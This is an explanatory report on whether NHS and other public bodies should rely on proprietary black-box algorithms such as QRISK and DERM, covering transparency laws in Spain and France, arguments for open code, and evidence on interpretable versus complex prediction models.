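# Proprietary Black-Box Algorithms in the NHS and Other Public Bodies: Whether to Rely on Them and What Transparency to Require

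## What a proprietary black-box algorithm is, and where the NHS uses one

An algorithm is a fixed procedure that turns inputs into an output. In public services the inputs are usually facts about a person, and the output is a score, a category or a place in a queue. Officials and doctors followed such procedures on paper long before they had computers. Most now run as software, and public bodies get much of it from suppliers, meaning the outside companies and other organisations that build or sell it.

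A black box is a system whose users cannot follow how it gets from inputs to output. An algorithm is proprietary when a supplier owns it and restricts who may see, copy or change it. The combination matters most when the output is used in a consequential decision, meaning one that materially affects a person's treatment, money, liberty or legal position. The National Health Service (NHS), the UK's tax-funded health system, makes such decisions constantly. Its tools range from an equation that anyone can download to neural networks whose inner workings only their makers have seen.

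### Secrecy and complexity

Users may be unable to see how a system works for two unrelated reasons. Its owner may treat the workings as a trade secret, which is commercially valuable information that the law protects because its owner keeps it hidden. Or the system may be so complex that nobody can trace why a particular patient got a particular score, even if the owner publishes everything. A court order or contract clause can quickly end the secrecy, but it does not make a complex system easier to understand.

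QRISK3 is a fairly simple algorithm that estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. GPs use the estimate when they discuss statins with patients. ClinRisk, which owned the algorithm at the time, released the formula and its coefficients under an open licence.

The previous version, QRISK2, was closed at first, although its calculations were no harder than they are today. Outside developers could not freely build on it until May 2010. Digital Health's *QRISK2 goes open source* (2010) reports that Nottingham University and the software company EMIS opened it that month, when it was already running in EMIS systems that covered 52 per cent of UK GP practices. The Strategy Unit, an NHS team of analysts, complains that external providers who sell planning figures to NHS managers also hide their data and methods behind "commercial confidence", when there is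 typically little real invention to protect.

Complex but published systems are newer. One example is MedGemma, Google's neural network for medical text and images, which anyone who accepts the licence terms can download. A neural network passes its input through many layers of arithmetic, using numbers it learned from examples. The smaller version of MedGemma has about four billion of these numbers, and a doctor who had them all would still not know why it called a particular X-ray abnormal.

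DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy) sorts images of suspicious skin lesions. It is complex because it is an ensemble, meaning several models working together, and closed because the company Skin Analytics sells its assessments to the NHS but keeps the model private.

*Black Box Medicine and Transparency* (Ordish, Brigden and colleagues, 2020) reports that some participants at a 2019 workshop for clinicians and patient representatives called the idea of a black box inherently flawed, saying that any machine-learning model is interpretable to a person with enough knowledge. That may be true for a specialist with enough time, but the user of a medical tool is more often a GP with a ten-minute appointment. Few GPs know QRISK3's coefficients by heart either, but a GP who doubts a QRISK3 score can ask someone independent to work through it, which isn't possible with a proprietary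 black box.

### What the code shows and what the weights hold

Calls for transparency are often demands for a program's source code, its human-readable instructions. How much the code would reveal depends on how the developers made the system. A diagram in *A right to explanation* (2024), by the Cambridge health-policy think tank PHG Foundation, contrasts classical programming, where people put in rules and data and get answers out, with machine learning, where they put in data and answers and get rules out.

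In a traditional program, the code contains every rule the program follows. Someone who reads the line "if the patient is over 65, add two points" knows that the program adds two points for every patient over 65, and can spot the error if the programmer typed 56 instead.

QRISK3 sits somewhere in between. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017), in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, fitted it to the records of 7.89 million patients, so a statistical method chose the numbers. But there are few enough of them to print. The equation has this form:

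risk = 1 − S^exp(L)

S is the chance that a reference patient goes ten years without a heart attack or stroke. L adds up the actual patient's differences from the reference patient, each multiplied by its coefficient (some of the terms also vary with age). In an invented example, with S at 0.98 and L at 1.5, the risk is 8.7 per cent. If the same patient has one more condition, with a coefficient of 0.4, L rises to 1.9 and the risk to 12.6 per cent. Current UK guidelines count 10 per cent or more as high risk. *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction*, the paper behind a proposed successor called QR4, uses the same threshold. Anyone who has the file can therefore see that this one coefficient moves the patient into the high-risk group.

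Reading the code does not work for a large neural network. The code can be a few hundred lines long, and it mostly tells the computer to multiply, add and pass the result on. The same code that grades moles could sort photographs of dogs if it were loaded with different weights, which are the numbers a model learns from data. The weights determine most of what the model does, but there are millions or billions of them, and they are unlabelled. Someone who has the weights can run the model on thousands of chosen cases and examine its inner layers. This is far more useful than having the code, but it is more like running experiments than reading.

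Training data can be even more revealing. If a skin tool was trained on very few images of dark skin, that alone is a reason to distrust it on dark skin, and one table in the development records would show this. The code is still somewhat useful because it contains the steps around the model, such as how the software handles a missing blood test and what score triggers a referral. A mistake in those steps can harm a patient just as a bad weight in the model can.

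### The rungs of transparency

There are several levels of transparency between total secrecy and total openness, and most disputes are about how much to disclose and to whom.

| Rung | What a person who reaches it can do | Who has most use for it |
|---|---|---|
| That the system exists | Ask about it, object to it, request records | The public; the affected person |
| Its purpose and inputs | Notice wrong or irrelevant data | The affected person |
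| Its test results | Judge how often it errs, and on which patients | The buyer; the public, through researchers and journalists |
| Its logic | Explain or contest a particular result | The affected person; the buyer's own staff |
| Its code | Find programming errors, rebuild the tool | Auditors; other developers |
| Its weights and data | Rerun it, probe it, look for unequal error rates | Auditors |

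In this report, an auditor is someone other than the maker who examines the system in a structured way. A supplier can give one audience a level of access that it denies to others. For example, a hospital may see, under a confidentiality clause, test results that patients never see. Query access lets a person feed inputs to a system and observe the outputs without seeing how it works inside. A buyer with query access can run its own tests instead of relying on the supplier's results.

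Clinicians seem to examine only some aspects of an algorithm before choosing it. At a 2019 workshop, Ordish and colleagues found broad agreement that healthcare professionals look for a CE mark (the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European safety rules) or a recommendation from NICE, the body that assesses treatments and technologies for the NHS. Those who looked further asked about training and test data and about outputs, but not necessarily about how the model weighted each feature. The workshop had only eight listed attendees, so this is weak evidence. If it is typical, publishing code and weights will help clinicians mainly when other people examine them on clinicians' behalf.

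The highest level of transparency may be impossible even when the supplier is willing. During the QR4 study, only the authors had access to the patient records, under licence agreements that protect confidentiality. This restriction was unrelated to commercial secrecy, and no procurement clause would make the records publishable.

### Where the NHS uses such tools

Some NHS tools advise a clinician, some put patients in order, and a few can settle a case without a doctor looking at it.

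QRISK only advises, but it does so on an enormous scale. Julia Hippisley-Cox, the professor who led its development, co-owned ClinRisk with her husband until 2023, according to her University of Oxford staff profile, *Professor Julia Hippisley-Cox*. That year a health charity received all the shares as a donation, and the company became Endeavour Predict, a community interest company that licenses software to NHS and private bodies. The formula is free, but the paid licence provides a maintained calculation engine, which QRISK's website describes as a registered class 1 medical device. A draft NHS specification for GP software, *Calculate QRISK®3 Scores* (2024), would let suppliers either connect to Endeavour's service or build the published algorithm themselves, and would require the software to let GPs view the algorithm's details on screen.

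QRISK3 is a published formula that NICE recommends, but most scores in 2023/24 came from the older QRISK2. The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, counted about 8 million QRISK2 scores that year, 92 per cent of the total, according to Pulse's *Ongoing QRISK calculator saga impacting patient safety and GP workload, BMA warns*. The other 8 per cent came from GPs typing 22 items by hand into the QRISK3 website, which now carries a notice that health professionals should not use it for direct patient care. QRISK2 leaves out seven factors that QRISK3 includes, among them migraine, severe mental illness and corticosteroid prescriptions, according to PDA's *Potential loss of access to integrated QRISK tool* (2023), written for pharmacists.

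The BMA apparently attributed the delay to worries about funding and liability. Ardens, which makes templates for GP systems, declined to build a QRISK3 calculator on safety grounds, while Primary Care IT's *QRISK3 Calculation in EMIS* offers a limited version under a special licence from Endeavour Predict. ClinRisk had attached a warning to the code that it could not stop someone from accidentally altering a coefficient, and that faulty copies could lead to the wrong treatment. Opening the code removed the secrecy, but somebody still had to take responsibility for each working copy, and for years hardly anyone would.

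Organ offering is an example of ranking by an algorithm with no private owner. NHS Blood and Transplant, a public body, runs the scheme and publishes its rules in *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). Livers from most adult donors who die by brain-stem criteria are offered to named patients in an order that, for non-urgent adults, depends on a score of expected benefit. Surgeons decide whether to accept an offer, but the ranking strongly influences who gets a liver because surgeons can only accept livers they are offered. NHS Blood and Transplant also publishes documents on how the score is maintained, such as *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a committee paper on re-estimating its parameters.

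DERM comes closest to making the decision itself. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) allows its use for three years, while the NHS collects more evidence, in patients whom GPs have referred urgently with suspected skin cancer. Digital Health's *NICE recommends AI skin cancer detection system for NHS use* notes that the tool may redirect benign cases to non-urgent pathways. In *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS*, the company's chief executive, Daly, describes it as the only AI that the NHS can deploy autonomously with core funding, except that a dermatologist reviews patients with the two darkest skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale. The exception comes from NICE, but the rest is the supplier's description of its own product.

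NICE's assessment of DERM, its regulatory class and its price are public, but the model is not. NICE's *The technologies* gives a discounted price of £35.90 per referral for buyers who share later biopsy results with the company. The NHS should keep its own copy of those results, because they are needed to count the tool's mistakes. Elsewhere in imaging, algorithms usually advise doctors. Stroke units, for example, use software from the company Brainomix that highlights signs of a stroke on brain scans for a doctor to confirm.

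Online triage is the fastest-growing use. Most English GP practices now have online consultation systems, according to The Healthcare Today Podcast's *Making AI work for GPs and patients*, whose guests discuss a project that uses AI to pick out the urgent requests when dozens arrive at once. Private companies own many of these systems. For example, the health-technology firm Huma bought the triage company eConsult. The NHS also plans a national tool in the NHS App, which would use AI to direct patients to a GP, a pharmacy or A&E. Stan (2026), in *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul*, reported that it would reach 200,000 people in its first year and that health leaders questioned the evidence for it. Full rollout should follow by April 2028, according to GMJ News' *NHS to Deploy AI for Patient Triage in Digital App* (2026). These announcements disclose that the tool exists and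 what it is for, which are the two lowest levels of transparency. Although such a tool officially only gives advice, a patient who follows its advice to visit a pharmacy may never reach a doctor who could disagree with it.

Ordering a waiting list by date needs no model, but an analyst writing for NHS Midlands and Lancashire points out that ordering patients purely by time waited is itself a choice to ignore everything else about them. Hospitals that want to weigh more than the date need software to do it, and some of them manage their lists with tools on a national data platform supplied by the American company Palantir. This kind of software ranks patients or helps staff to rank them, and who can inspect the rules depends on who wrote them. The Strategy Unit published its own work on waiting lists with code and data.

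### Why a public buyer is different

A private firm that buys a bad forecasting tool loses its own money, and its customers can leave. NHS patients have some choice of hospital, and a few can pay for private care, but they do not choose the algorithm. The liver policy covers every liver from a deceased donor in the UK, so a patient who distrusts the ranking has no other list to join.

Public bodies must also often give reasons for their decisions. English law imposes no general duty to do so, but courts require reasons where fairness demands them, and statutes often do too. PHG Foundation names administrative law, the law that governs public bodies, as one possible source of a duty to explain, alongside medical negligence, device regulation and human rights. It finds two more in the GDPR, the European data-protection law that Britain kept after Brexit: a right to explanation under Article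 22, which Parliament has since rewritten for the UK, and a general principle of transparency. The GDPR binds companies as well, but administrative law mostly does not apply to private buyers. An official who cannot follow how a tool works can give little reason for a decision beyond the tool's score.

QRISK3 was built using patient records that GP practices across the country contributed to a research database free of charge. The NHS now also pays for the product. NHS England's *DHChecks -Endeavour Predict* (2024), the award notice for a cardiovascular risk calculator, lists a contract worth £34,000 over 29 months. The copy of the contract attached to the notice is redacted, even though the sum is small and the formula has been public for years.

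## The case for publishing what public money pays for

Lawyers, scientists and campaigners who call on public bodies to publish their algorithms often want different things. A lawyer may want the logic by which a program decides who gets a benefit. A medical statistician wants a copy of the model to run on other patients, and a free-software campaigner wants a licence that lets any public body reuse and change the code. A public body can provide one of these and withhold the others. Who paid also matters, because some arguments for publication apply to any tool the state uses and some only to tools the state paid somebody to build.

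### Rules that decide entitlements

A program that decides benefit claims applies the same instructions to every claimant. The instructions therefore work as a rule, and under the rule of law people can read the rules that bind them. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American law professor Danielle Citron made this argument in detail about US welfare systems.

American agencies must normally publish a draft of a general rule and invite comments. When they decide one person's case, they must give that person notice, reasons and a chance to be heard. Citron objects that automated systems make rules and decide cases in a single step, without either set of safeguards. When programmers turn a policy written in English into exact instructions, they routinely change its substance, often without meaning to. People outside the agency cannot see these changes or object to them.

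Her main example is Colorado's benefits system, into which programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were not in any law. Another denied it to pregnant women whom federal law entitled to cover. The system also asked food stamp applicants whether they were beggars, and Citron could not find out whether a programmer or an official had come up with the question. When she requested the system's decision tables, she received only the corrections, so her count leaves out any wrong rule that nobody had noticed.

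Citron wants suppliers to publish their source code, and she suggests that the federal government make this a condition of its technology funding. She also wants agencies to run test cases written by independent policy experts before they accept a system. She says agencies should consult the public where code adds something new, as the beggar question arguably did, but need only correct a plain mistranslation, like the cancer rule. They would therefore not have to consult on every line of code. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) go further, arguing that automation can throw away the expertise that justifies having agencies at all, and that an agency should adopt a tool only if it strengthens that justification.

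In Spain the journalism organisation Civio makes the same case about BOSCO, the program that determines who qualifies for a subsidy on electricity bills. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* argues that without transparency nobody can check such programs for mistakes or prevent arbitrary decisions. In 2019 Civio reported that errors in BOSCO were excluding people who qualified. Spain's Supreme Court granted Civio access to the code six years later. Civio's online case files include a functional analysis, which describes what the program is meant to do, and a set of use cases. The ministry supplied both after the national transparency council intervened.

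This argument supports publishing the logic, including the conditions, the thresholds and what counts as income. A written description may be enough for a claimant who wants to contest a refusal, but to catch a mistake like Colorado's, where the program did not follow the law, someone has to compare the description with the code. Citron was writing about programs whose rules people had typed in, and publishing a neural network would not give claimants such rules to read.

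### A model that others can run

A prediction model can work well on the patients its makers studied and badly on others, because hospitals differ in whom they treat and how they measure things, and both change over time. Statisticians therefore insist on external validation, which means testing the model on patients from places not involved in building it. One such test does not permanently establish that a model works, as *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues.

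Nobody can run these tests without the model. Van Calster, Wynants and colleagues, in *Predictive analytics in health care* (2019), conclude that developers must make the algorithm behind any medical prediction public. For black-box models, they consider working software essential because nobody could reproduce a score from a printed description. They call it unethical to hide an algorithm for commercial exploitation, because outsiders then cannot check whether it works as advertised or see when and how the owner has changed it. They want journals and funders to demand openness, and clinical guidelines to recommend only publicly available algorithms. If NICE applied that standard to all its guidance, it could keep recommending QRISK3 but would have to stop recommending DERM.

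Canadian Healthcare Technology reports a similar complaint from Benjamin Haibe-Kains, a biophysicist at the University of Toronto, about a much-publicised AI study by McKinney and colleagues. The study appeared without its code or models, so researchers elsewhere could not find out how to apply the system in their own institutions. Haibe-Kains thought the study was beautiful in theory but had little or no scientific value if others could not learn from it.

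Outsiders also need access to the model to adapt it. The first patient in the invented QRISK3 example had a predicted risk of 8.7 per cent. Suppose a region follows such patients for ten years and finds that only 6 per cent of them had a heart attack or stroke. Its analysts can raise S, the reference patient's chance of avoiding both, from 0.98 to about 0.986, which lowers the prediction to 6 per cent. The same change lowers the predicted risk of the patient with one more condition from 12.6 per cent to 8.8, which takes that patient out of the high-risk group. An analyst who saw only the scores could make this correction by rescaling them, but would need the formula to change the weight that the model gives to one condition.

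*Better, broader, safer* (Goldacre and Morley, 2022), a government-commissioned review that draws on discussions with more than 300 people, applies the scientific argument to the NHS's own statistics. One senior NHS analyst said that analysts had been told to check a company's count of patients with certain conditions in different areas. The work had cost a substantial sum, and the analysts could neither replicate it nor see how it worked. The senior analyst doubted there was much to hide beyond "some codelists and date ranges", meaning lists of diagnosis codes and the periods they covered.

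According to the review, studies of the same question often give different answers, sometimes strikingly so, as they did on ethnicity and COVID-19. The cause may be the choice of patients, how researchers cleaned the records, or the statistical model, and other researchers struggle to tell which without the code. In the summer of 2021, the review team looked for the code behind pandemic research and found no analysis code for the Office for National Statistics' COVID-19 reports or for Public Health England's reports on topics such as ethnicity. OpenSAFELY, a research platform that Goldacre leads (an interest declared in the review), shared all of its code automatically.

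### Code that the public owns

Goldacre and Morley argue that code commissioned by the state should belong to the public, just as a household owns the kitchen extension it pays a builder to make. They want all such code for preparing and analysing health data to carry an open licence, such as the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change it. Researchers and suppliers could ask in advance for an exception on published criteria. All but a very small minority of the suppliers the review team consulted accepted openness for work made to order.

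The Free Software Foundation Europe, a charity, campaigns for this principle across all of government under the slogan "Public Money? Public Code!". *Public code does not stay public by itself* (Näder, 2026) describes the aim as publicly financed software that administrations can use, understand, share and improve. Publishing code saves money when two councils need the same program, because the second need only pay to adapt what the first has paid for and published. Open code also makes a public body less dependent on one supplier. A council that has the right to change its software can hire another company if the original one raises its prices or closes. Without that right, it has to accept the supplier's terms or start again.

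Both benefits require more than letting people read the code, because copyright generally stops a council from reusing published code unless the owner grants a licence. The fiscal argument therefore supports a right to reuse, which is a separate demand from the claimant's wish to see the logic or the statistician's wish to run the model.

Open code still costs money because somebody has to write and maintain it, as GP practices found when they waited years for a working QRISK3 calculator. Goldacre and Morley acknowledge this, and add that paying the original team to stay involved is often worthwhile because that team knows which designs it tried and rejected. They also considered letting NHS bodies share code only among themselves. They decided against it because the NHS consists of hundreds of separate organisations that often work with universities and companies, so policing access would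 be enormously expensive.

According to the Bennett Institute's *Better broader safer uses of data help data saves lives* (2022), the government's health data strategy of June 2022 took up the review's findings, though Goldacre directs the institute and had reason to welcome the strategy. The commitment has not lasted. Näder reports that NHS England has been withdrawing code from public view since May 2026, although its own standard requires new code to be open and reusable.

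### Tools that the state did not pay to develop

Suppose that a company develops a skin-cancer model with its own money and charges the NHS for each referral it assesses, as Skin Analytics does for DERM. The fiscal argument barely applies here, because the NHS has bought a service and owns no part of the model. Goldacre and Morley call it "very reasonable" for suppliers to keep the rights in what they created earlier at their own expense, and they say that innovators who invest in digital tools may expect a commercial return. Their demand for open code covers the work of managing and analysing NHS data, so it would leave the skin-cancer model closed.

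Public bodies sometimes contribute something other than money, such as patient records or biopsy results. Goldacre and Morley recommend that the NHS negotiate co-ownership of products that depend on its data. That would give the NHS part of the value but might not open the model. The Strategy Unit suggests agreeing a fair price for opening outside analysis that contains a real invention. This could be good value for a planning model that dozens of NHS bodies would otherwise each pay to use, but the owner of a product with customers around the world would probably ask for more than the NHS could save.

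The scientific argument is just as strong when a private investor has funded the tool, since a missed melanoma harms the patient just as much. The need for outside testing may even be greater. *Availability of Evidence for Predictive Machine Learning Algorithms in Primary Care*, a systematic review, found too little public evidence about such tools, especially those with a CE mark or approval from the FDA, the American regulator. Tools that the reviewers found in scientific journals generally had more public evidence than those they found only in the regulators' databases.

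Publication is harder to enforce when a company neither publishes papers nor takes grants, because journals and research funders have no leverage over it. Guideline writers and buyers would have to insist instead. They may also settle for less than Van Calster and colleagues want. A company could allow most of the testing by giving independent researchers a working copy under contract. This would keep its product from competitors, but hospitals could not adapt the model for themselves.

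The rule-of-law argument depends on what the tool decides. If a supplier's program decides who gets a subsidy, its rules bind claimants whoever owns them, and an agency should not be able to avoid publishing a rule by buying it from a company. This is why Citron demands source code from suppliers. The skin-cancer model is different because it estimates a medical fact and does not define an entitlement. However, the score below which a patient leaves the urgent pathway is still a rule, and the NHS could publish it without seeing the model's weights.

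### France's publication law

France's Digital Republic Act of October 2016 wrote the rule-of-law demand into law. It requires all but the smallest public bodies to publish online the rules of the main algorithms they use in decisions about individuals. A letter announcing such a decision must mention the algorithm, and the recipient can ask for the rules and the main features of how the body applied them. Under a 2017 decree, the answer must include the data used and their sources, the weight of each parameter in that person's case, and how far the algorithm contributed to the decision. The public body has these duties even if someone else wrote the algorithm, though secrets protected by other laws can limit what the person receives.

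The form in which code is published affects whether others can analyse it. The source code of APB, then France's national university admissions system, first came out in 2016 as scanned PDFs. These might have been enough for a lawyer who wanted the logic on record, but developers had to rewrite the code in machine-readable form before they could analyse it. Domagala, Pénicaud and Chignard, who worked on transparency policy for the British and French governments, describe this problem in *Open Algorithms* and point out that analysis had been the main reason for publishing the code.

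Parcoursup replaced APB in 2018, and that May the ministry put the new system's code online as ordinary source files. The code covers the national stage, which sends out offers by working down each course's ranked list of applicants. University staff draw up those lists, and many use a spreadsheet or similar tool to score applicants on their school marks and other data. These local formulas stayed secret. To keep staff deliberations confidential, the 2018 law behind Parcoursup treated the transparency duties as met once applicants knew they could ask for the criteria and reasons in their own case. In April 2020 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, upheld this arrangement on the condition that each institution publish its criteria after the admissions round and say how far it used algorithms. Institutions need not publish the formulas themselves.

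Under APB, the national program ranked applicants to many oversubscribed courses, using rules such as where they lived and, as a last resort, a random draw. Under Parcoursup, the individual courses rank applicants, but they don't have the full duty to publish that applies to the national program. A rejected applicant can now study the national program without learning which weights put her so far down a course's list.

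Enforcement is also weak. Domagala and colleagues report that France has no systematic sanctions, that people find it hard to obtain redress, and that appeals and information requests about algorithms are rare. Some agencies did not realise that the law applied to them. An official in charge of opening up algorithms recalled agencies saying they had none because they had no "super-machines". The official's team had to ask instead whether the agency had any systematic procedure that turned data into a result that informed a decision.

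### Who reads the code

Few of the people an algorithm affects could read its code, and most would not want to. Domagala and colleagues cite a warning from the researchers Ananny and Crawford that showing people how a system works does not mean they will understand it. Too much information can also overwhelm officials. In French tests of algorithms that assess the risk posed by ships, it led some staff to trust the data scientists blindly.

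Most people do not read source code, but they can benefit when others check it, just as they benefit when lawyers, analysts and reporters read statutes and company accounts. A few journalists at Civio checked BOSCO, which helped people who had wrongly lost the electricity subsidy, whether or not they understood software. Goldacre and Morley expect open NHS code to bring the same benefit, because experts and other users can spot problems that the original team missed.

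This reply holds only where somebody is willing to examine the algorithm. A national subsidy attracts reporters, but outsiders may never read one hospital's formula for ordering its waiting list. The rarity of information requests in France suggests that a right to ask is not enough to make people look. Readers also cannot force a correction. The Denver Post wrote about Colorado's unlawful treatment of cancer patients in May 2005, but programmers did not fix the rule until March 2007.

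## The case for using only models that people can read

Patients cannot understand how a neural network makes decisions by reading its published weights. Some researchers therefore want public bodies to make consequential decisions using only models simple enough for a person to follow each step, such as a points score or a short list of rules. Researchers usually call these readable models interpretable.

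Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for using only models that people can read in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argued against colleagues who accept black-box models and try to explain their outputs afterwards.

### Why an explanation must be wrong somewhere

An after-the-fact explanation uses a second method to give an approximate account of a black box's output. Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to predict who will miss an appointment. Analysts could fit a simple model to the network's outputs and use it to tell a patient that she scored high because she had missed two earlier appointments.

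Rudin argues that such an explanation cannot match the network completely, because if it did, the hospital could use the explanation instead of the network. An explanation that matches the network for 90 per cent of patients is wrong for the other 10 per cent, and a patient cannot tell which group she is in.

An explanation can also match the outputs but give the wrong reasons. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race still mattered after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear, which ProPublica's model could not capture, and that it may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. If so, a defendant told that he scored high because he was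 black would have been given the wrong reason.

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the regions that most affected the output. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one explaining the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other for a flute. They look essentially the same, because a map shows which region mattered but not how the network used it. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues have similar doubts about explanations in medicine, but they would judge tools by their results rather than insist that people be able to read them.

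### Why a readable model probably exists

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth for most tables of records, where each column has a natural meaning, such as age or blood pressure. Patients might reasonably prefer black boxes if they predicted much better, but many different models often fit the same table about equally well. The Rashomon set, named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, contains every model whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to include a simple model.

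Noise in the outcomes helps to explain why the set of models nearly as good as the best is often large. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 20 of them return to hospital within a month. No model that uses only those records can separate the 20 from the 80. The best model would give everyone a risk of 20 per cent, and a points score can do that as well as a neural network can. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that noise makes complex models more likely to overfit, which means learning chance patterns in one sample. Analysts then turn to simpler kinds of model, and a larger share of those are nearly as good as the best.

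This makes a readable model likely but does not guarantee one. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) accepts that the effect may be weaker where outcomes are not noisy.

Somebody also has to find the readable model. One method that Rudin describes searches for the model with the lowest value of

share of cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule is worth having only if it reduces the share of errors by at least one percentage point. The search is computationally hard, and many organisations have no analysts trained to do it. Rudin thinks the effort is worthwhile when a flawed model could do serious harm. The effort may also improve accuracy. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more accuracy by interpreting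 the results and correcting the data.

### A points score that a patient can check

A program called RiskSLIM produced one of Rudin's examples, a reoffending score with five items, each worth plus or minus one point. The totals run from −1 to 4 and correspond to risks from 11.9 to 95.3 per cent.

An NHS score could work the same way. Suppose a hospital sends a nurse to visit discharged patients whose risk of emergency readmission within 30 days is at least 25 per cent.

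| Fact in the record | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more emergency admissions in the past year | 2 |
| Aged 75 or over | 1 |
| Heart failure | 1 |
| Lives alone | 1 |

The hospital converts the total into a risk with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(4 − total)):

| Total points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 1.8% | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% |

A woman of 78 with heart failure scores two points, which puts her risk at 11.9 per cent, too low for a visit. Her discharge letter lists the points, and she notices a zero beside "lives alone". The record still says that she lives with her husband, who died in March. She can find this error and report it without knowing any statistics. The correction gives her a third point, which raises her risk to 26.9 per cent and entitles her to a visit.

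She can also object to the score itself, which gives no points for her poor eyesight. A doctor who can see the omission can take her eyesight into account separately. Rudin says that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current offence and that many judges may not know this.

A short score also gives staff fewer chances to make typing mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 4 per cent of forms with four entries.

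### What readability costs in accuracy

Most medical comparisons use the AUC, which is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who goes on to have the event than to a random patient who does not. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The readable model in these comparisons is usually logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about the patient by a coefficient and adds up the results, much as QRISK3 does.

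Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, collected 71 medical studies from 2016 and 2017 that had tried both machine learning and logistic regression. In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the average difference in performance was zero. In the 137 at high risk of bias, machine learning had an advantage equivalent to raising an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81. Much of its apparent advantage may therefore have come from poor testing, such as tuning a model on the same patients used to judge it. However, the margin of error around the zero average allows a true difference of about 0.03 or 0.04 in either direction at an AUC of 0.75. The methods are also old, since 22 of the 26 studies with neural networks used only one hidden layer.

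*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) found that a linear model with two features performed nearly the same as COMPAS, which has 137. The two features were age and number of past convictions, according to the business school Chicago Booth. Rudin reports that a model with only three rules also performs similarly to COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences.

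Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the exercise on the same Florida data. COMPAS was right 65 per cent of the time and their logistic regression 68 per cent. In two other datasets, ten extra facts about things like work and drug use helped the regression rank people by risk. Cutting a model down to two features can therefore make it worse at ranking people, but a regression with 15 features is still readable.

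COMPAS is a weak benchmark because experts designed it by hand rather than with machine learning. The comparison shows that an expensive, secret questionnaire may add nothing to two facts already on file, but it doesn't show what a modern neural network could do with the same records.

Newer studies test stronger models, both readable and black-box. For the readable ones, many studies use additive models, which have one curve for each input and add up the values from the curves. A doctor can see from the age curve how risk rises with age. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 tables of data and found no strict trade-off. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested their own additive model on 300 tables, where it ranked in the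 top third of more than 30 methods. In 40 further tests, they held back a whole region of the data to see how the models performed on unfamiliar cases. The additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a strong black box made of many decision trees. This would be useful to a hospital whose patients differ from those in the training data.

These additive models may not be easy to read. The one that Dimitriadis and colleagues tested also fits a surface for every pair of inputs, so a model with 20 inputs has 190 surfaces. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that such surfaces are often too irregular for a practitioner to check against existing knowledge of the subject. Koike's simpler shapes came close to matching their accuracy on six tabular datasets.

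Recent medical results vary more. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares an additive model with the best black boxes on survey answers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study of 227,087 adults who had heart surgery in the UK. The other figures below come from three reviews: *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, *Clinical prediction rules for cognitive outcomes post-stroke* and *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak*.

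| What the models predict | AUC, readable | AUC, complex |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, from survey answers | 0.843 | 0.844 |
| Death in hospital after heart surgery (UK) | 0.817–0.818 | 0.834 |
| Stroke treatment that reopens an artery without helping the patient | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Cognitive impairment after a stroke | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Leak after stomach cancer surgery | 0.775 | 0.846 |

The first two rows deserve the most weight, because their models were tested on the same large groups of people. The three reviews averaged separate studies, so the readable and complex models were mostly tested on different patients, and the leak figure for complex models comes from only two models. In the heart surgery study, the readable model was EuroSCORE II, an older published formula, and some of the gain may have come from fitting the new models to newer patients. Even if all of the gain came from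 complexity, the better model would correctly rank fewer than two extra pairs of patients in every hundred.

The most serious challenge now comes from tabular foundation models. These are large neural networks that developers train in advance on millions of simulated tables, and that can then make predictions from a new table without further fitting. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) reports results for 51 general tables, in which such networks took the top places and the best linear model had an average rank of 31 out of 37. When *TabArena* (2025) introduced the benchmark, the leading method already scored 0.54 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.03 for the best linear one.

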